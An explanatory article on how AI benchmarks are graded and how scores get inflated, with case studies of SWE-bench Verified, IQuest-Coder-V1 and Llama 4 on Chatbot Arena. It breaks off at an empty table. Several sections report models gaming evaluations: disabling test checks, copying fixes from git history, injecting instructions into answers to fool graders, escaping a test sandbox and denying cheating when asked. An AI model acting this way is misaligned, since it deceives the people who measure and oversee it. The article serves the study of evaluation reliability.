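# Automated Grading Rubrics for AI Benchmarks and Their Resistance to Gaming

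## How benchmark answers are graded and how scores can be gamed

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, which researchers use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) models. A grader, which can be a test program, a person or another language model, scores each output. Benchmarks used to consist mostly of questions with one right answer, which a short program could check. Many newer ones use tasks closer to what people do at work, such as repairing software, advising a client or building a financial model. Good answers to these tasks vary too widely for an answer key to list them all.

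Scores matter outside research too. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), an interview with the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, poor results on a US defence agency's speech benchmark in 1987 helped to dry up AI funding for years. In 2012 a neural network's win on ImageNet, an image classification benchmark, brought the money and interest back. Today the stakes are more often commercial. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that AI companies promote new models with their coding scores and buyers use the same scores to choose tools. A developer therefore gains from a higher score even if the model has not improved. How easily a score can rise without the model improving depends a good deal on the grader.

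### Kinds of grader

The simplest grader uses a fixed rule to compare a model's final answer with a reference answer. This method, called exact matching, takes little compute, gives the same result every time, and suits multiple-choice and numerical questions. It doesn't check the reasoning, so a lucky guess gets full credit. It also rejects correct answers written in a form its programmer did not foresee. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives an example from CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing published research. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" when the reference answer was "96.124991…". After researchers fixed the faults they had found and made the software around the model less restrictive, Claude scored 95%.

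That was an extreme case, but the direction of the error is typical. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of automatic checkers. On mathematics questions, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers accepted only 86 to 93% of all correct answers. On general science questions, they accepted as few as 35% of correct answers.

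Closed questions may also test a different skill from the one that matters. *SoK*, a review of ways to grade legal answers, cites an experiment in which help from GPT-4 raised law students' performance on multiple-choice questions by 29 percentile points but did not improve their essays (Nagl, 2026).

A better way to check software is to run it. A unit test is a small program that checks whether code behaves as required. SWE-bench Verified, a set of repair tasks from public software projects, relies on such tests. Any code that behaves correctly passes, however it is written. But the tests miss faults that nobody thought to test for, and they don't measure whether the code is readable or fits the rest of the project. Gupta and Joshi report that when researchers gave HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems, 80 times as many tests, pass rates fell by as much as 28.9%. Added tests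 can also fail correct code. On MBPP, a similar benchmark, only about half of the solutions that passed the original tests but failed an extended set were wrong.

Legal advice cannot be tested by running it, as code can, so benchmark designers increasingly use an LLM judge, a large language model that grades the output of another. They give the judge a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, usually weighted, for scoring one answer. The judge normally decides for each criterion whether the answer meets it. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, recommend putting each criterion to the judge in a separate request, so that a good impression on one does not influence the grading of the next.

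A judge of this kind can recognise the same idea in different words, which exact matching cannot, but it needs guidance on what to look for. In one study that Nagl reviews, models graded German criminal-law solutions without a rubric or a sample solution, and their grades had almost no correlation with human grades. Other studies found that judges without a reference answer agree with experts only on questions the judges could have answered themselves. A rubric supplies much of the knowledge the judge would otherwise need, but answers earn no credit for anything the rubric's author left out.

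Side-by-side comparison uses no list of criteria. A person or a model picks the better of two answers, and many such choices are combined into a ranking. This can capture an overall quality that separate criteria miss. But the ranking is relative, so the best of ten bad answers still comes first. Nagl adds that picking a winner doesn't show how either answer measures up to a stated standard, and that LLM judges comparing pairs tend to favour longer answers and to be influenced by the order of the answers.

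### From criteria to a score

Most rubric benchmarks use some version of one formula:

score = (sum of the weights of all criteria met) ÷ (sum of the positive weights), clipped to the range 0 to 1

Negative weights stand for faults, so an answer "meets" a negative criterion by committing the fault. Clipping means that a result below 0 counts as 0. Suppose a tenant asks how to get a deposit back from a landlord, and a lawyer has written this invented rubric:

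| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| States the legal deadline for returning the deposit | +10 |
| Advises the tenant to demand an itemised list of deductions | +6 |
| Mentions the small-claims court | +3 |
| Tells the tenant to withhold rent from the next landlord | −8 |

The positive weights add up to 19. An answer that meets the first, third and fourth criteria earns 10 + 3 − 8 = 5 points and scores 5/19 = 0.26. If the model adds one sentence about an itemised list, the answer also meets the second criterion and its score rises to 11/19 = 0.58, even though the bad advice about rent is still there. Anyone who knows or can guess the rubric can gain points by adding sentences like this.

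Some rubrics contain a blocker, a criterion whose failure sets the whole score to zero. If the itemised list were a blocker, the first answer would score 0. Blockers are meant to stop many small merits from outweighing one fatal mistake, as they can in a weighted sum. Nagl describes a Polish study in which an LLM judge, given the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis, gave three model-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The examining committee had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors. A blocker might not have helped, because the judge would still have had to notice the errors, and nobody tested this.

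Whether a benchmark clips each answer's score or only the average can change the result. For example, one answer to the tenant's question might score 11/19 and another, containing only the bad advice, −8/19. Clipping each answer separately raises the second score to 0, the same as a blank answer's, and gives an average of 0.29. Clipping only the average keeps the negative score and gives 0.08. Rao and Callison-Burch clip each answer, while *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a rubric benchmark of legal and financial advice, clips only the average.

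### Grader errors and agreement

A false positive is a wrong or poor answer that the grader accepts. A false negative is a correct or good answer that it rejects. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers accepted, and the false negative rate is the share of right answers rejected. If a model answers a fraction *p* of the questions correctly, its expected pass rate is

*p* × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − *p*) × false positive rate

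Gupta and Joshi cite an LLM judge with a false positive rate of 33.6% and a false negative rate of 16.2% on a set of 500 mathematics problems. If those rates held for every model, one that was right 20% of the time would score about 44% and one that was right 80% of the time would score about 74%, which would halve the gap between them. In practice, the rates vary between models. In one study in the same survey, a checker caught 68% of a weak model's errors but only 17% of a strong model's.

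In Gupta and Joshi's survey, LLM judges lean towards accepting answers, but not all of them do. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) traces their mistakes on rubric criteria to two causes. Judges treat partial evidence as if it satisfied the whole criterion, which produces false positives. They also add requirements that the rubric does not contain, such as particular wording, which produces false negatives. Three leading models had similar overall accuracy but made largely different mistakes. On research tasks, their errors overlapped by only 16.1% on average, so changing the judge can change which answers pass.

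A rigid rule can grade the same work less accurately than an LLM judge. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026), a benchmark on finding security flaws, compared the two on a set of runs with 106 real successes. The rule required the repaired version of the program to run cleanly. It accepted 52 runs, of which 50 were real successes, and missed the other 56. The LLM judge accepted 102 runs, of which 99 were real successes, and missed seven.

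To find out how far to trust a judge, researchers compare its verdicts with those of human experts. Raw agreement flatters the judge, because two graders who mark most criteria as met will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa subtracts that luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two graders agree on 80 of 100 criteria, and each marks 60 as met. By chance, both would say "met" in 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of cases and "not met" in 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so chance agreement is 0.52. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) = 0.58, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. If each grader had marked 90 criteria as met, chance agreement would be 0.82, and the same 80% agreement would give a kappa slightly below zero. Kappas in the middle of the range are common for real judges. Two that Rao and Callison-Burch compared agreed on 78.5% of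 criteria, for a kappa of 0.53.

Macro F1 is the other usual measure. The F1 for a verdict is twice the number of criteria on which both graders gave that verdict, divided by the number of times the two graders gave it in total. *LiveMedBench* (2026), a medical benchmark, defines macro F1 as the plain average of the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met". In the example with 60 criteria marked as met, the graders agree on "met" for 50 criteria and on "not met" for 30. F1 is 100/120 = 0.83 for "met" and 60/80 = 0.75 for "not met", so macro F1 is 0.79. Since the two verdicts count equally, a judge cannot do well by saying "met" to everything.

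Experts disagree with each other, so how well a judge agrees with them should be compared with how well they agree among themselves. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports that a judge reached a macro F1 of 0.698 against physicians on a health benchmark, compared with 0.672 for physicians against one another. But the same judge gave one model 6.9 points more than its published score on the full benchmark and 11.6 points more on the hard part, and the difference came from the judge. Good agreement with people therefore does not make scores from two judges comparable, and a developer who is free to choose the judge has some influence over the score.

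### Routes to an inflated score

The most familiar way to inflate a benchmark score is to train the model on leaked test items. Contamination, the presence of benchmark questions or answers in a model's training data, lets the model recall answers it should work out. Filters that search for identical text miss paraphrases. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites an experiment in which training on reworded test items raised a small model's score to the level of the far larger GPT-4.

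The obvious defence against models training on the test items is a held-out set, meaning items that the makers keep from the public and from model developers. Angulo and colleagues argue that it prevents only this one problem. A medical question may be secret even though the published case report it is based on is in the training data. A question may ask the model to forecast an event that happened before its training ended. Or a question may be new but follow a pattern so common in the training data that the model can answer it without the reasoning it was meant to test.

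A developer can also tune a model to a known test or rubric without using the test items, by choosing training data that suits the kind of task being tested. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) distinguishes this "training on the test task" from contamination. Some of this training improves the skill itself, and a model trained on legal memos may well write better ones. The score is misleading when the gain doesn't carry over to work outside the benchmark, as when a model has learned to add a sentence that rubrics tend to reward. Even a held-out set leaks a little if developers can submit to it repeatedly, because each returned score gives some information about the hidden items. *BAITBENCH* (2026) lists this route alongside leaks through the data.

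Developers can also inflate scores by choosing which results to publish. Suppose a company tests ten versions of a model on 100 questions, and every version has a true success rate of 50%. Luck alone spreads the scores by about five points in either direction, and the best of the ten will typically score near 58%. If the company publishes only that result, the score is accurate but gives a false impression. Retries have a similar effect within a single task. Anthropic explains the measure pass@k, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts. A model that succeeds 30% of the time has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. Reporting that figure is legitimate if the developer discloses the number of attempts, but comparing it with a rival's single-attempt score is misleading.

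The remaining ways to game a score arise during the test, and they have grown with the use of agents, which are models that use tools such as a web browser or a command line over many steps. An agent can look up the answer. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three increasing degrees of this: the search may return pages about the benchmark, the wording of the question, or the question together with its answer. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited every run. Under the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Earlier audits had found far less cheating. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, found successful cheating in 0.3% of the logs for one cybersecurity benchmark at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation,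 a figure they give as a lower bound.

An agent can also target the grader instead of the answer. Hamin and Edelman found models that disabled the checks inside unit tests. Others crashed a server by flooding it with traffic instead of exploiting the flaw the task was about, which produced successes in 4.8% of the logs for one internal benchmark. Gupta and Joshi report that some LLM judges approve a response consisting of a single colon. In tests that Nagl cites, attacks that hid instructions in an answer succeeded against rubric graders 56.9% of the time on average.

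Angulo and colleagues distinguish lookup, which changes the information the model has about the answer, from grader manipulation, which changes how the grader treats an answer that is already fixed. Shutting off the internet helps against lookup but does not make a grader harder to fool. In July 2026, models being tested on a cybersecurity benchmark broke out of their closed environment and into another company's systems. The incident is hard to classify because the operator first said that the breach had reached an answer key, while independent investigators concluded that the attack was aimed at the grader.

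### Developers and models

An inflated score looks the same whoever caused it, but the remedy depends on who did. Some gaming is a developer's decision. Choosing the best of many versions to publish is always deliberate, and training towards a particular test usually is.

Much contamination is accidental, because developers collect enormous amounts of training text from the web and that text includes public benchmarks. Test environments can also expose answers by mistake. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes two models from the company Poolside, reports that the official versions of all four agent benchmarks it used gave access to answers, through leftover version histories or web search. Poolside removed the histories, offered the fixes to the benchmarks' maintainers, and found no significant cheating when it then checked its own runs. A developer that skipped these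 steps could have published inflated scores without knowing it.

In reward hacking, a model raises its score without doing the intended task, and without being told to. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told groups of agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, before any agent could see a teammate's work, 33% cheated. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, that all five cheated, and that most denied it when asked. Telling models not to cheat only partly helps. The strictest of Kouremetis's instructions cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight of the 22 models still passed tasks by cheating, and with four models an instruction made the cheating worse.

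Cheating rates vary widely between models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In December 2026, the rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

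The developer may still be responsible for the habit. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave coding models unseen problems in an environment that could not leak the answers. Nearly every model still searched for them, mostly on the hardest problems, looking first in the project's history and then in the whole file system. Gui thinks the models learned this shortcut in training environments that did leak answers. This can't be proven from the logs, which only record the searches. But it fits Gray Swan's figures better than the idea that more capable models simply cheat more, since one of the strongest models available had the lowest cheating rate.

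## SWE-bench Verified: public coding tasks graded by unit tests

SWE-bench is a benchmark of 2,294 programming tasks from open-source projects. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 that software engineers checked by hand. After OpenAI published the subset in August 2024, AI companies routinely quoted their scores on it when they released a model. Because the tasks and their solutions are on the public web and all grading is done by unit tests, the benchmark is open to leaked answers and grading errors, and researchers have found many cases of both.

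### From bug report to score

Each task begins with an issue, a bug report or request posted on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A developer later resolved the issue with a pull request, a set of proposed changes that the project's maintainers accepted. SWE-bench draws these pairs from 12 Python projects, with more than half coming from two. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, counts 850 from Django, a toolkit for building websites, and 386 from SymPy, a mathematics library.

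The pull request supplies both a reference solution and the tests. Its changes to the program itself form the "gold patch", and the tests that the developer added or changed form the "test patch". The makers store these with a copy of the code from just before the fix. Grading then works as follows:

1. The model gets the issue and the old code, which is what a maintainer would have had, as Epoch AI, a research group, points out. It does not get the gold patch or the tests.
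2. The model writes its own patch, a list of lines to add, remove or change.
3. A program applies this patch to the old code inside a Docker container, a closed-off software environment, and then installs the developer's test files.
4. The program runs two groups of tests. "Fail-to-pass" tests failed on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. "Pass-to-pass" tests passed before the fix and should still pass after it, so they catch patches that break something else.

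The task counts as solved only if every test passes. The program never compares the model's patch with the gold patch.

The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, marked some correct patches as wrong. Some tests required details that the issue did not mention, some issues were too vague, and some tests failed because of the operating system or Python version. OpenAI hired 93 developers to check 1,699 tasks for these faults, with three people independently reviewing each task. The 500 tasks that passed became SWE-bench Verified.

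Scores on the subset climbed quickly. According to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the best models could solve 40 to 52% of the issues in early 2025. By February 2026 the top score was 80.9%, though it had risen only six points in the previous six months. Epoch AI once described the benchmark's error rate as relatively low, but now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

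### Tests that reject correct solutions

On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, and it urged other developers to stop too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to faulty tests and contamination.

OpenAI audited the 138 problems (27.6% of the benchmark) that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the full 500. The rate is probably much lower among the other problems, because o3 solved them reliably, which would be unlikely if their tests rejected correct solutions.

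Secondary accounts disagree about whether the tests were too strict or too lenient. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* that incorrect solutions could pass them, but OpenAI reported that the tests "reject functionally correct submissions". The audit found false negatives and did not measure how often the tests accept bad patches.

OpenAI sorted most of the faults into two kinds. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow because they required one particular way of writing the solution. For example, one issue for the code-checking tool Pylint was a request to show type information in diagrams. The developer who fixed it wrote a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests load by name. That name doesn't appear in the issue, so a working solution with a differently named function fails before any test of its behaviour runs.

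In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description did not ask for. One SymPy pull request fixed three issues, but the benchmark's description covers only one. Models often fixed that one correctly and failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

Such faults lower a model's score. A model that failed all 82 faulty problems and solved everything else would score 83.6%, not far above the best score at the time. So the slow progress OpenAI had noticed may have been partly because few unsolved problems remained that a model could fairly be expected to solve.

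### Evidence that models had seen the answers

Some models did better on the faulty problems than they should have. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One, from Django, requires a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that such a parameter had been added in about version 4.1 and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. The parameter appears in Django's public release notes.

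OpenAI then looked for contamination more systematically. It used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had the task description, the gold patch and the tests, and could try different prompts over 15 turns. A judge model rated how much the questioned model revealed. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away, and OpenAI's staff manually reviewed the examples they published.

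All three models had memorized some of the answers. GPT-5.2 reproduced the change to Django's login code, including the exact new condition, from a fragment of the task description. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method that a fix to the astronomy library Astropy changed, and quoted a code comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash produced details of a task's description and gold patch from the task's identification number alone.

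These exchanges leave little doubt that the models were trained on some of the problems. It is less clear how much this raised their scores, because OpenAI published examples but no count of the tasks affected, and a model that can recall a fix under persistent questioning may not use it in an ordinary run. The `edit_only` case is better evidence of an effect on scores because GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter while solving the problem.

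That case also links OpenAI's complaints about faulty tests and exposure to the benchmark in training. A test that requires the developer's choice of name fails models that work from the issue alone, which gives an advantage to models that memorized the name in training. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected such exposure.

### IQuest-Coder-V1 and the repository's history

A model can also find the answer during the test. On 1 January 2026, IQuestLab, the AI research division of the Beijing hedge fund Ubiquant, released the IQuest-Coder-V1 family of coding models and claimed a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified. That would have put a freely downloadable model with 40 billion parameters ahead of Claude Opus 4.5.

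Within days, people found that the model had cheated. Git, a tool programmers use to track changes, stores a project's history in a hidden folder. In the test environment that IQuestLab used, this folder still contained changes made after the issue was reported, including the developer's fix. The model ran `git log`, a command that lists past changes, and copied the fix. Wang, Li and colleagues report that it got roughly a quarter of its correct answers this way.

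IQuestLab corrected the score to 76.2%. According to aicybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1* (2026), a post on a technology blog, the lab had used outdated Docker images (the templates from which containers are built) and reran the benchmark in the official environment. IQuestLab's model card, *IQuest-Coder-V1-40B-Instruct*, now gives the corrected score and links to a clarification about the model's performance. *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) gives 76.2% without mentioning the earlier figure.

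The technical report attributes the corrected score of 76.2% to a variant called Loop and lists only 70.4% for the standard 40-billion-parameter Instruct model. The standard model's card presents 76.2% as a result for the whole family, so a hurried reader could easily mistake it for that model's own score.

The original score of 81.4% represents 407 solved tasks, and the model copied roughly 100 of those answers. If it could not have solved any of those tasks without copying, the corrected score would have been about 61%. But the score fell by only 26 tasks, to 76.2%. Two runs of the same model never match exactly, but the most likely explanation is that the model could have solved most of the copied problems itself and copied when that was easier. The share of copied answers can therefore greatly overstate how much a score was inflated. Running the test again without the leak gives a better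 estimate.

One commenter on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, argued that IQuestLab had probably made an honest mistake, because it had published the logs of its runs. Another replied that the researchers would have caught the problem at once if they had looked at a single output. Both points seem fair. Publishing the logs suggests that the lab didn't mean to cheat, but a lab should read some of its logs before announcing a record score. One of SWE-bench's authors added that the benchmark's current code and images no longer had the leak.

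Yang and colleagues describe a filter that the lab used against contamination, which removed overlaps with common benchmarks from the training data. The filter could not help here because the answers were in the test environment. They also describe reinforcement learning in which agents worked on software projects and earned rewards for passing tests. If those environments also contained later fixes, the training would have rewarded copying. Gui suspects that other coding models learned to copy this way.

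### Wrong patches that pass

Even without copying, a patch can pass the tests and still be wrong. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, a paper for the software engineering conference ICSE 2026, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined the accepted patches of three coding agents: CodeStory, Learn-by-interact and OpenHands.

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developer changed in the pull request. A project usually has many others, so a patch can pass while breaking something that only those files check. When the researchers ran every available test file, an average of 7.8% of the accepted patches failed. Excluding those patches lowered the agents' scores by an average of 4.5 percentage points.

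Some wrong patches may also pass the full suite, so the researchers built a tool called PatchDiff to look for them. It finds functions that the project's own tests call and that lead to the changed code. It then shows a language model the agent's patch and the gold patch, and asks for a test that passes with one and fails with the other, which would show that the two behave differently. PatchDiff found a difference for 29.6% of the accepted patches.

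One of these patches addressed a false error in SymPy. When users turned off automatic evaluation, the program reported imaginary coordinates even when there were none. The developer fixed the faulty check, while CodeStory's patch skipped it whenever evaluation was off. This removed the false error but also let imaginary coordinates through. The benchmark's tests did not cover that case, so the patch passed.

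A difference in behaviour is not always a mistake, because an issue may have several reasonable solutions. The researchers therefore examined 77 of the differing patches by hand, judged 28.6% of them certainly incorrect, and estimated from this that 11.0% of all accepted patches were wrong. The paper gives the resulting inflation as 6.4 percentage points in its introduction and 6.2 in its abstract. This estimate covers three agents from around the end of 2024 and relies on a small sample, but the 7.8% figure required no extrapolation or judgement about what the issue meant.

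### Patches that maintainers would not merge

In March 2026, METR asked whether project maintainers would accept the patches that pass the tests. It recruited four active maintainers, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn and one each from the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. These three projects account for 95 of the 500 tasks.

The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The benchmark's tests had passed 265 of them and failed 31. The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally would, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each patch. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave their main reason, and estimated how close it was to being mergeable. METR told them to ignore the usual requirement that contributors supply tests, and this favoured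 the models.

Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, and a strict reviewer might reject good human work too. To allow for this, METR mixed in 47 human-written gold patches, which the projects had originally merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. For example, if maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34% of the tasks, its adjusted rate is 50%.

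After this adjustment, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. On average, the models' pass rates were 24 percentage points lower under the maintainers than under the automated grader (35 points lower without the adjustment). Maintainers rejected patches for poor style, for breaking other code, and for failing to fix the issue. METR also tried counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. Scores were still about half of what the tests gave, so objections to final details can't explain the gap.

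The "about half" figure is rough because the adjustment behind it relies on only 47 gold patches. With so few, the true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, so a raw rate of 34% could adjust to anywhere from 42% to 62%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The maintainers may also have recognised some old fixes from their own projects, which would make human work look better than it should. Neither problem is big enough to close the gap.

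METR warns against reading the result as a limit on what the models can do. Each agent got one attempt with no chance to revise it, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a reviewer comments. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints about style. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and much stronger models have come out since. METR found signs that maintainers' acceptance was rising more slowly than test scores, by about 10 points a year. But the difference more than halved and was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only the models that had been the best at their release.

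One of METR's checks found few false negatives (good patches that the tests reject), while OpenAI's audit found many. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests, and its check of 31 failed patches supported this. The patches covered 27 issues, and the tests had wrongly rejected a good patch on only one. The samples explain some of this difference, since OpenAI picked problems that a strong model kept failing, and METR's three projects don't include Django or SymPy. The standards also differed. By OpenAI's standard, it is an error to reject a patch that does what the issue asks, but a maintainer might still find that patch too untidy to merge.

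### Different remedies for leaks and weak tests

Better tests would not have caught IQuest-Coder-V1, because the patches it copied were the developers' own fixes. Those fixes pass every test in the project, and maintainers accept them as readily as any other human work. Stopping this kind of leak requires a clean environment, with later repository history deleted and internet access shut off, and someone who reads the logs.

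A clean environment doesn't prevent contamination, because the model has already learned the answer in training. The remedy is to use problems the model has not seen. OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark of longer tasks. In OpenAI's contamination test, leaks were rarer on that benchmark and no model reproduced a complete gold patch. In the blog post *How Code is Evaluated in Benchmarks*, pakodas notes that Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified to 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, and blames memorisation for the original score. Some of the drop must come from the harder tasks, though, and how much can't be determined from the two scores alone.

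New problems do not improve the grading. The same post reports that an independent audit in May 2026 found errors in 32% of SWE-bench Pro's checks. If tests are too narrow or too wide, the benchmark's makers can rewrite the description to state what the tests require, or drop the unfair tests. Either change would also remove much of the advantage a model gets from remembering the developer's choices.

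Tests that accept wrong patches need to be stricter. Running each project's full suite is an easy first step. The benchmark's makers can also add tests like PatchDiff's, once a person has confirmed that they check something the issue asks for. Without that check, a stricter suite may reject more correct solutions, as the extended tests for MBPP did. The makers must also protect the test results themselves, since Wang, Li and colleagues found that a submitted patch can falsify them.

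Maintainers rejected some patches for poor style, which even a perfect test suite would miss. Judging style requires a reviewer or a rubric, so the coding company Cognition built its FrontierCode benchmark around rubrics from maintainers.

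## Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena: testing many versions and publishing the best

IQuest-Coder-V1 copied answers on its own, and its developer apparently didn't notice. With Llama 4, released in April 2025, Meta itself chose to test many private versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking site, and then to advertise the release with the score of a version that nobody outside the company could download.

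### How votes become a ranking

Chatbot Arena started in 2023 at the University of California, Berkeley, and has since renamed itself LMArena and then Arena. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie.

Simply counting wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. The site instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that gives each model a strength. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, give its formula:

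chance that A beats B = strength of A ÷ (strength of A + strength of B)

A program finds the strengths that best fit all the recorded votes. It can rank two models that have never been compared directly, provided they have opponents in common. The site converts the strengths to a scale like the one used for chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time, and a 20-point lead about 53%.

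The method assumes that the votes behind each score are an unbiased sample. This assumption fails if a developer enters several versions and publishes only the one that scored best.

### The Maverick that Meta did not release

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick. Maverick immediately took second place on Chatbot Arena with 1417 points, above OpenAI's GPT-4o and just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). Meta's announcement credited the score to an "experimental chat version", a phrase that was easy to miss. Willison reported the second-place ranking in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, then added a correction.

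LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes that version's answers as long and heavily formatted, with many emoticons. When LMArena adjusted for length and formatting, the experimental version dropped from second place to fifth. The downloadable version of Maverick ranked 32nd. Many models on the list are only a few points apart, so 32nd place is less bad than it sounds, though still far below second.

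LMArena complained that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised to please voters, though Meta had not broken any explicit rule. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants". Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate rumour that Meta had trained Llama 4 on test sets. He blamed the uneven quality users saw on early problems in the services running the models.

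In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him as saying that the team used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. LeCun was leaving on bad terms, but Meta's own small print had already disclosed the use of different models.

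### Private versions and unequal data

Singh and colleagues' study, published at the end of April 2025, combined records of two million contests covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the site, and they began the study after noticing that Cohere's model appeared in few contests.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" counted private versions by collecting contests from the site between January and March 2025 and identifying who made the anonymous models. Meta had 27, all in March, Google had 10, the startup Reka had one, and academic laboratories had none. Meta had another 16 on the site's separate ranking for image understanding. Each developer saw all its versions' scores but did not have to publish any of them.

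LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejects the charge of favouritism. LMArena argues that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI, but this comparison leaves out Meta and Google, the two heaviest users. LMArena also promised to state explicitly that developers may test several versions, which suggests that the old policy had not made this clear.

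Developers that test private versions get data as well as scores, because a developer that runs its own model receives every question sent to it. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (whose files anyone can download) together received 29.7%. LMArena objected that the paper put the share for open models at under 9% when the true figure was 40.9%. Most of this disagreement is about which models count as open. The smaller figure covers only fully open-source models, and adding the open-weight ones brings it to 38.6%.

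The questions are useful for training because some of them recur. Of the questions asked in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model that differed only in the share of training examples taken from the Arena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult questions from the site, and GPT-4o judged each copy's answers against those of a small Llama model.

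| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while general knowledge fell slightly, so the training helped with this kind of question and little else. LMArena replied that the experiment proved nothing about human votes because it used an LLM judge and a fixed set of questions. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard's rankings correlate at 98.6% with the site's. But a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for one trained on Arena data, which could learn a style that the judge rates higher than people do. The experiment makes a real advantage likely but does not show how large it would be on the site.

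### What the best of 27 is worth

A score based on a limited number of votes is partly luck, and its standard error measures the typical size of that luck. With a standard error of 10 points, about two-thirds of scores land within 10 points of the true value. Getting a standard error that small takes about 1,200 votes when the model faces evenly matched opponents.

Suppose a developer tests 27 versions that are all equally good. Each has a 2.3% chance of scoring more than 20 points too high. The chance that none of them does is 0.9772^27, or 54%, so there is a 46% chance that at least one does. On average, the highest-scoring version scores almost exactly two standard errors, or 20 points, too high.

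| Equally good versions tested | Expected excess of the best score |
|---|---|
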